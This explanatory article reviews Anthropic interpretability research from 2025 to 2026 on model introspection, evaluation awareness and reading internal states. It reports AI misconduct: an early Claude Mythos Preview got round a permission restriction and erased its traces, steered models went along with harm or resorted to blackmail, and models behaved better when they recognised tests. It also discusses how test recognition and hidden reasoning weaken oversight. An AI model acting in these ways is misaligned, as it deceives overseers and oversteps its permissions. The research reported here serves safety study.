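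Their controls also show how unreliable the "yes" answers are. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Under strong injection at one of the more reliable layers, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and in 16.3% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injections in itself more often than it gave any of these other answers at that layer, so a bias toward "yes" explains only part of the effect.

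In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied how Gemma 3 27B detects injected patterns. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "No" by default. Many weaker features respond to injected patterns and suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the gates to the values they had without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

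They also have a good argument that detection isn't simply a push towards "yes". Among easily detected concepts, a pattern and its exact opposite both triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs they tested. That could not happen if detection depended on a single direction in the activations.

The ability appeared only after post-training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions from each training stage, it emerged at the stage that used pairs of better and worse answers. Training may also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that causes Gemma to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs of an injection inside Qwen-32B even when the model answered that there was none. Claude's 20% may therefore understate what it can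 detect, although neither group tested Claude.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the most serious criticism in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. Lindsey's trials contained either an injection or nothing unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd, without recognising that it was internal. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often labelled these prompts as injected thoughts. When given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

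Singh and colleagues argue that detection alone cannot establish introspection, because a simple rule that reports tampering whenever activations grow too large would also detect injections. They do not conclude that models lack introspection. Lindsey had made a similar concession when he suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. The disagreement is largely about whether anomaly detection counts as introspection.

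Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, argue that a model's report of an internal change can count as introspection if it depends on that change through an internal route and doesn't just translate the change directly into an answer. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model where it was. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw on and the test needed no grader. Three small open models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Injecting random patterns of the same size produced results below chance.

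This experiment addresses the worry about yes-bias well, since a general push towards "yes" cannot help a model pick out the sixth position. It is weaker evidence of how often models succeed, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best in preliminary trials. It also doesn't test whether a model can tell an injection from a strange prompt.

The criticism by Singh and colleagues is limited because a prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations, so a model could detect the change correctly and be wrong only about its source. They accept that a model might monitor its states without knowing what caused them. Their result still undercuts the stronger claim that these models recognise injections as such, and whether Claude would do better on their test is unknown.

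Even plain anomaly detection could matter for safety testing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, one reader pointed out that Anthropic had used steering to stop a model from recognising a test. This method would work poorly in the long term if models learned to detect the steering, though the reader doubted that current models could detect it well enough for this to matter much.

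### How the finding reached the public

Searches found no thread on Lindsey's X account about the study, so his press interviews are the best record of how he explained it. According to Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025), he avoids "self-awareness" because of its science-fiction connotations, and Anthropic chose "introspective awareness" because the company had no results showing self-awareness. That term is narrower, but Singh and colleagues think it still encourages readers to imagine a dedicated faculty for inspecting one's own mind.

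Lindsey told VentureBeat that, for now, people "should not trust models" to explain their own reasoning. He added that, for every result in the paper, he knew of "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that could produce it. But in the same interview he said of a model with an injected concept, "It knows that this is what it's thinking about." That claim goes further than his paper, which does not directly demonstrate metacognitive representations. The thousands of "apples" have since made the claim look doubtful, at least for Qwen.

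Some of the coverage was less precise. VentureBeat used the phrase "genuine self-awareness" in a subheading and reported a clear trend towards better introspection in more capable models. But Lindsey told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line", and only Opus 4 and 4.1 stood out in his paper. VentureBeat also attributed the rhyme-planning result from March to this study. Axios wrote that models answer questions about their internal states with "surprising accuracy", although the best ones failed about four times in five.

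The Decoder's *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal states* was closer to the evidence, and its summary called the ability highly unreliable. Transformer's subtitle originally quoted Claude's "intrusive thought" about "betrayal". Transformer changed it after a reader objected that the researchers had picked that concept and could have picked a cheerful one.

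### What it says about consciousness

In some trials Claude described an emotional reaction to an injected concept such as "shutdown" or "appreciation". Lindsey could verify that the model had detected the concept and named it correctly, but he couldn't check the claimed feelings.

Lindsey wrote that the results could arguably be evidence for a form of access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and report. They do not address phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience). How much the results matter depends on the theory of consciousness. Under higher-order theories, a conscious mind must represent its own states, so the unproven fourth criterion would be important. If consciousness depends on a biological brain, the experiments have little bearing on it. He advised against drawing strong conclusions about AI consciousness.

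VentureBeat's article also mentioned that Kyle Fish, Anthropic's AI welfare researcher, had estimated a roughly 15% chance that Claude has some level of consciousness. His estimate did not come from these experiments.

Anthropic has since described a "privileged mental workspace" inside Claude, the J-space, which the company says Claude can use for deliberate reasoning. The description resembles global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to information broadcast widely within a mind. Lindsey had listed that theory among those whose implications would depend on the underlying mechanism. A workspace of this kind would strengthen the case for access consciousness but would not change the case for subjective experience.

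## Reading Claude's internal states before release, September 2025 to December 2026

A model's reports about itself are unreliable, so finding out what lies behind its behaviour requires looking at its activations. Lindsey's team did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it, and he explained the results in a thread on 29 September 2025. He described the work as, to the team's knowledge, the first white-box audit of a frontier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives the details. The team began by looking for anything that had changed inside the model during post-training, but soon focused on evaluation awareness.

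### When a model recognises the test

Developers test a model by putting it in invented situations where it could do harm, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that these scenarios were tests. When a simulated user kept reversing their political opinions, it replied, "I think you're testing me". Remarks or refusals like this appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated auditor, an AI system that invents scenarios and plays them out with the model.

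Outside testers found the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version made unprompted comments about the test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found that the model was sometimes more honest when its written reasoning showed that it had recognised a test. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the low rates of deception it had measured.

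If the model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and behaves better as a result, it will look safer than it is even when researchers score only the transcripts that don't mention a test.

To check whether the model recognized tests without saying so, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer and compared an early post-training version of the model with the final one. In scenarios designed to tempt the model, the features whose activation increased most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so the increase could not have come from the model's remarks about tests.

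Training seems to have made the artificiality more prominent to the model but no easier for it to detect. When the UK institute asked directly whether a situation was a test or real use, the model did about as well as earlier models.

### Making the scenarios seem real

The researchers then steered against 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of short prompts. For one of the four, they subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". Steering against this direction should make the model represent a scenario as more real.

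Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in over 80% of 100 artificial scenarios and misbehaved in none. Steering against any of the 14 directions reduced these mentions. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% with the most effective directions and was between 0% and 5% with most of the others. Without steering, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios.

As a control, the researchers steered along ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the other features. Mentions of a test fell less, and the model never misbehaved. Strong disturbance alone therefore did not explain the misbehaviour. This control is less exact for the directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not adjust those directions to the same size.

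The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model mentioned a test every time and never misbehaved. Steering raised misbehaviour to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and misbehaviour stayed at zero even with steering.

In longer simulated conversations, two directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour well beyond the random controls. One was the "fake or suspicious content" feature. In one scenario, the model ran a mine whose toxic runoff was poisoning nearby villages. Normally it called the situation a test and refused to take part, which is little evidence of what it would do at a real mine. With the feature suppressed, it kept production going and called the harm to villagers a "manageable trade-off". In most of the new misbehaviour,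 the model similarly went along with a harmful situation rather than pursuing a plan of its own.

One weakness is that a direction may represent more than recognition of a test. Anthropic considered this unlikely, partly because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. That is a good defence of the pairs, but the "fake or suspicious content" feature also promotes the word "fraud", so suppressing it could make the model worse at detecting wrongdoing as well as staged scenarios.

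The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. Using an early version of the model, they ran each of the 100 scenarios ten times and set aside the runs in which the model mentioned a test. In the remaining runs, the features predicted good or bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. Silent recognition therefore probably affected the model's behaviour, but it explained little of the variation between runs.

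In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind joked that Anthropic seemed to have "magically solved alignment" until it turned out that Sonnet had realised when it was being tested. Anthropic's figures support the milder conclusion that this recognition accounted for part of the improvement over earlier models. Nanda also credited the success to a very simple tool, the difference between two prompts. That tool worked well, but in the longer conversations one of the two most damaging directions to suppress was a sparse autoencoder feature.

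### Claude Mythos Preview

Lindsey's thread of 7 April 2026 covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations. The team watched sparse autoencoder features during training to find episodes worth investigating, and used activation verbalizers to describe the model's activations in words. They found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness on 7.6% of turns. The 13% figure for Sonnet 4.5 counts transcripts where the model openly objected to the scenario, so the two figures are not comparable.

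The thread also described attempts at concealment. In one episode, the model lacked permission to make a change its task seemed to need. It found a way around the restriction and designed the workaround to remove its own traces. This and the other most serious examples came from early versions of the model, and Lindsey said such behaviour was much reduced in the version Anthropic released.

Features with labels such as "guilt" and "strategic manipulation" were active during misbehaviour of this kind. The model's removal of traces is evidence of concealment, whatever the features are called. The labels are much weaker evidence that the model knew it was doing wrong, felt bad about it, or was plotting.

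### What a label can establish

Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it promotes, and they often have a language model write the first draft of the label. A "guilt" label therefore means that the feature is active on text about guilt. It might be active because the model represents its own action as wrong, because someone in the conversation feels guilty, or because a story is likely to mention guilt next.

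In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Lindsey's colleagues Goel, Kauvar and Turner showed how misleading feature labels can be. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active, with similar example texts and similar promoted words. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature was for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When they asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

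They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify it. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the example texts alone and 0.446 when it also saw the promoted words. Information about which later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.381, and all three kinds of evidence together gave 0.355. The usual evidence for a label barely helped predict what a feature would do, though the researchers chose these groups to be difficult and there were only ten.

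Emotion features have the same problem. Goel and colleagues found several features for "desperation" and tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the scenario that had led older models to blackmail. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail the person, but strengthening the others did not. The researchers concluded from the features' connections to later features that the effective one concerns acting on desperation, while the others concern talking about it. The experiment shows that strengthening this feature can cause blackmail, but it doesn't show that Haiku felt desperate.

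Lindsey reports in his Mythos thread that activating features associated with bad behaviour can inhibit that behaviour, which is an even stronger reason not to read labels literally. If a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" were simply the model's plan to manipulate, strengthening it should produce more manipulation. A plausible explanation is that some of these features represent recognition that an action is wrong, and a model that recognises this more strongly is more likely to stop. Such a feature could still be a good warning sign, because it is active when something bad is happening, but suppressing it might make the model behave worse.

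### Turning activations into sentences

An activation verbalizer avoids some of these problems because it can produce a whole sentence, such as "the model suspects it is being tested." But nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so researchers have no known answers to train the verbalizer on.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper with Lindsey among its authors, got around this by training two copies of the model together. One, the verbalizer (AV), turns a list of activations h into a written description. The other, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers:

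h → AV → description → AR → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h because a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains.

The training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be faithful, or even understandable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Both networks start as copies of the model under study and share its knowledge. The verbalizer could add a plausible detail that the activations don't contain without making the reconstruction much worse.

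This makes the validation important. Across Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, descriptions became more informative as training went on and picked up facts about a user that the model could have inferred from context, such as occupation. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that other researchers had deliberately made misaligned. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

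This is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information, but weaker evidence that any single sentence in them is accurate. During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where Claude, in the paper's words, "believed, but did not say" that it was in an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. A verbalizer's sentence about belief or guilt needs this kind of check before anyone repeats it as a finding. So does the 7.6% figure, which is the share of turns with signs of recognition and could be too high or too low.

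### Did training remove the cause?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected that training had removed the warning signs but not their cause. If a model hides its workarounds because it has learned to finish tasks no matter what, training against the episodes that developers notice might teach it to avoid being noticed, or to stop the behavior only in situations that resemble the training.

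Evidence from Sonnet 4.5 gives this objection some support. Anthropic suspects that the model became more alert to tests because its safety training had expanded to cover test-like situations. The 100 artificial scenarios also closely resembled ones used in training, so good behaviour there may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

Anthropic's best reply also comes from that audit. Even when researchers used steering to suppress its recognition of tests, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. An earlier version from the same training run reacted much more strongly to the steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, so training had improved something besides the ability to spot a test. Features for "mystical", often harmful AI characters had also become less active. Staff who used early versions for ordinary work reported no systematic deception, and none of the features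 that grew during training were for deception or secrecy. Anthropic still called these experiments "far from airtight".

That is a reasonable answer to the claim that training only taught Sonnet 4.5 to pass tests. It does not settle the question for Mythos Preview, a different and more capable model. To answer Soares about that model, researchers would need to identify what caused the concealment in early versions and show that this cause is weaker in the released one, not just that there are fewer episodes.

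### The Jacobian lens and the workspace

In July 2026, the team published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, with Lindsey as corresponding author. The paper presents another way to find unspoken thoughts, called the Jacobian lens. It is used to look for words that a model is ready to output, whether or not it outputs them.

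A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the activations h at a middle layer and the outputs are the model's final scores for each word. For a word w, the method can be written as

J(w) = average over many texts of ∂(final score of w) / ∂h

strength of w in the current activations = J(w) · h

If the activations point in a direction that usually makes the model more likely to output "fake", the lens lists "fake", even when the model is writing something else. Together, these word-linked patterns make up the J-space.

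According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report what is in the J-space when asked what it is thinking about, and can change what is there on request. Other activations are harder for it to report. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with access consciousness in people, but take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

The comparison draws on the global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces their response and those of other invited experts. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey in May and June, and that the paper changed partly in response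 to their questions.

Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, an article for IBM, noted that both admirers and critics of the research often thought Anthropic was calling its models conscious. The Tom's Hardware headline, Martindale's *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (2026), was more careful and put "thoughts" in quotation marks. Anthropic's summary invites some of the confusion, since it describes a word in the model's J-space as being "on its mind".

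The lens has an advantage over feature labels in an audit because it defines each pattern by its usual effect on what the model says. But it produces separate words, which can be ambiguous. If "fake" appears while Claude reads an email, the model may be treating the whole scenario as fake, or just an invoice mentioned in it.

The readings can also be noisy. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported that some positions in the text corrupted the original average, which gave them the same weight as the rest. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. People outside Anthropic can also try the method. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on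 an open model.

### The priorities of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its main long-term goal, which was to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts work together, as attribution graphs try to do. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It monitors models for misalignment they don't put into words and investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how the effects of training generalise.

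One reason to read a model's internal states is that its written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it does. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models now also misbehave outside invented scenarios. Claude and other systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to explain why.

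Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He thereby concedes much of Soares's worry, though his remarks don't establish whether the cause of any particular episode survived training.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had made a similar change a year earlier, gave the Sonnet 4.5 audit as its motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.
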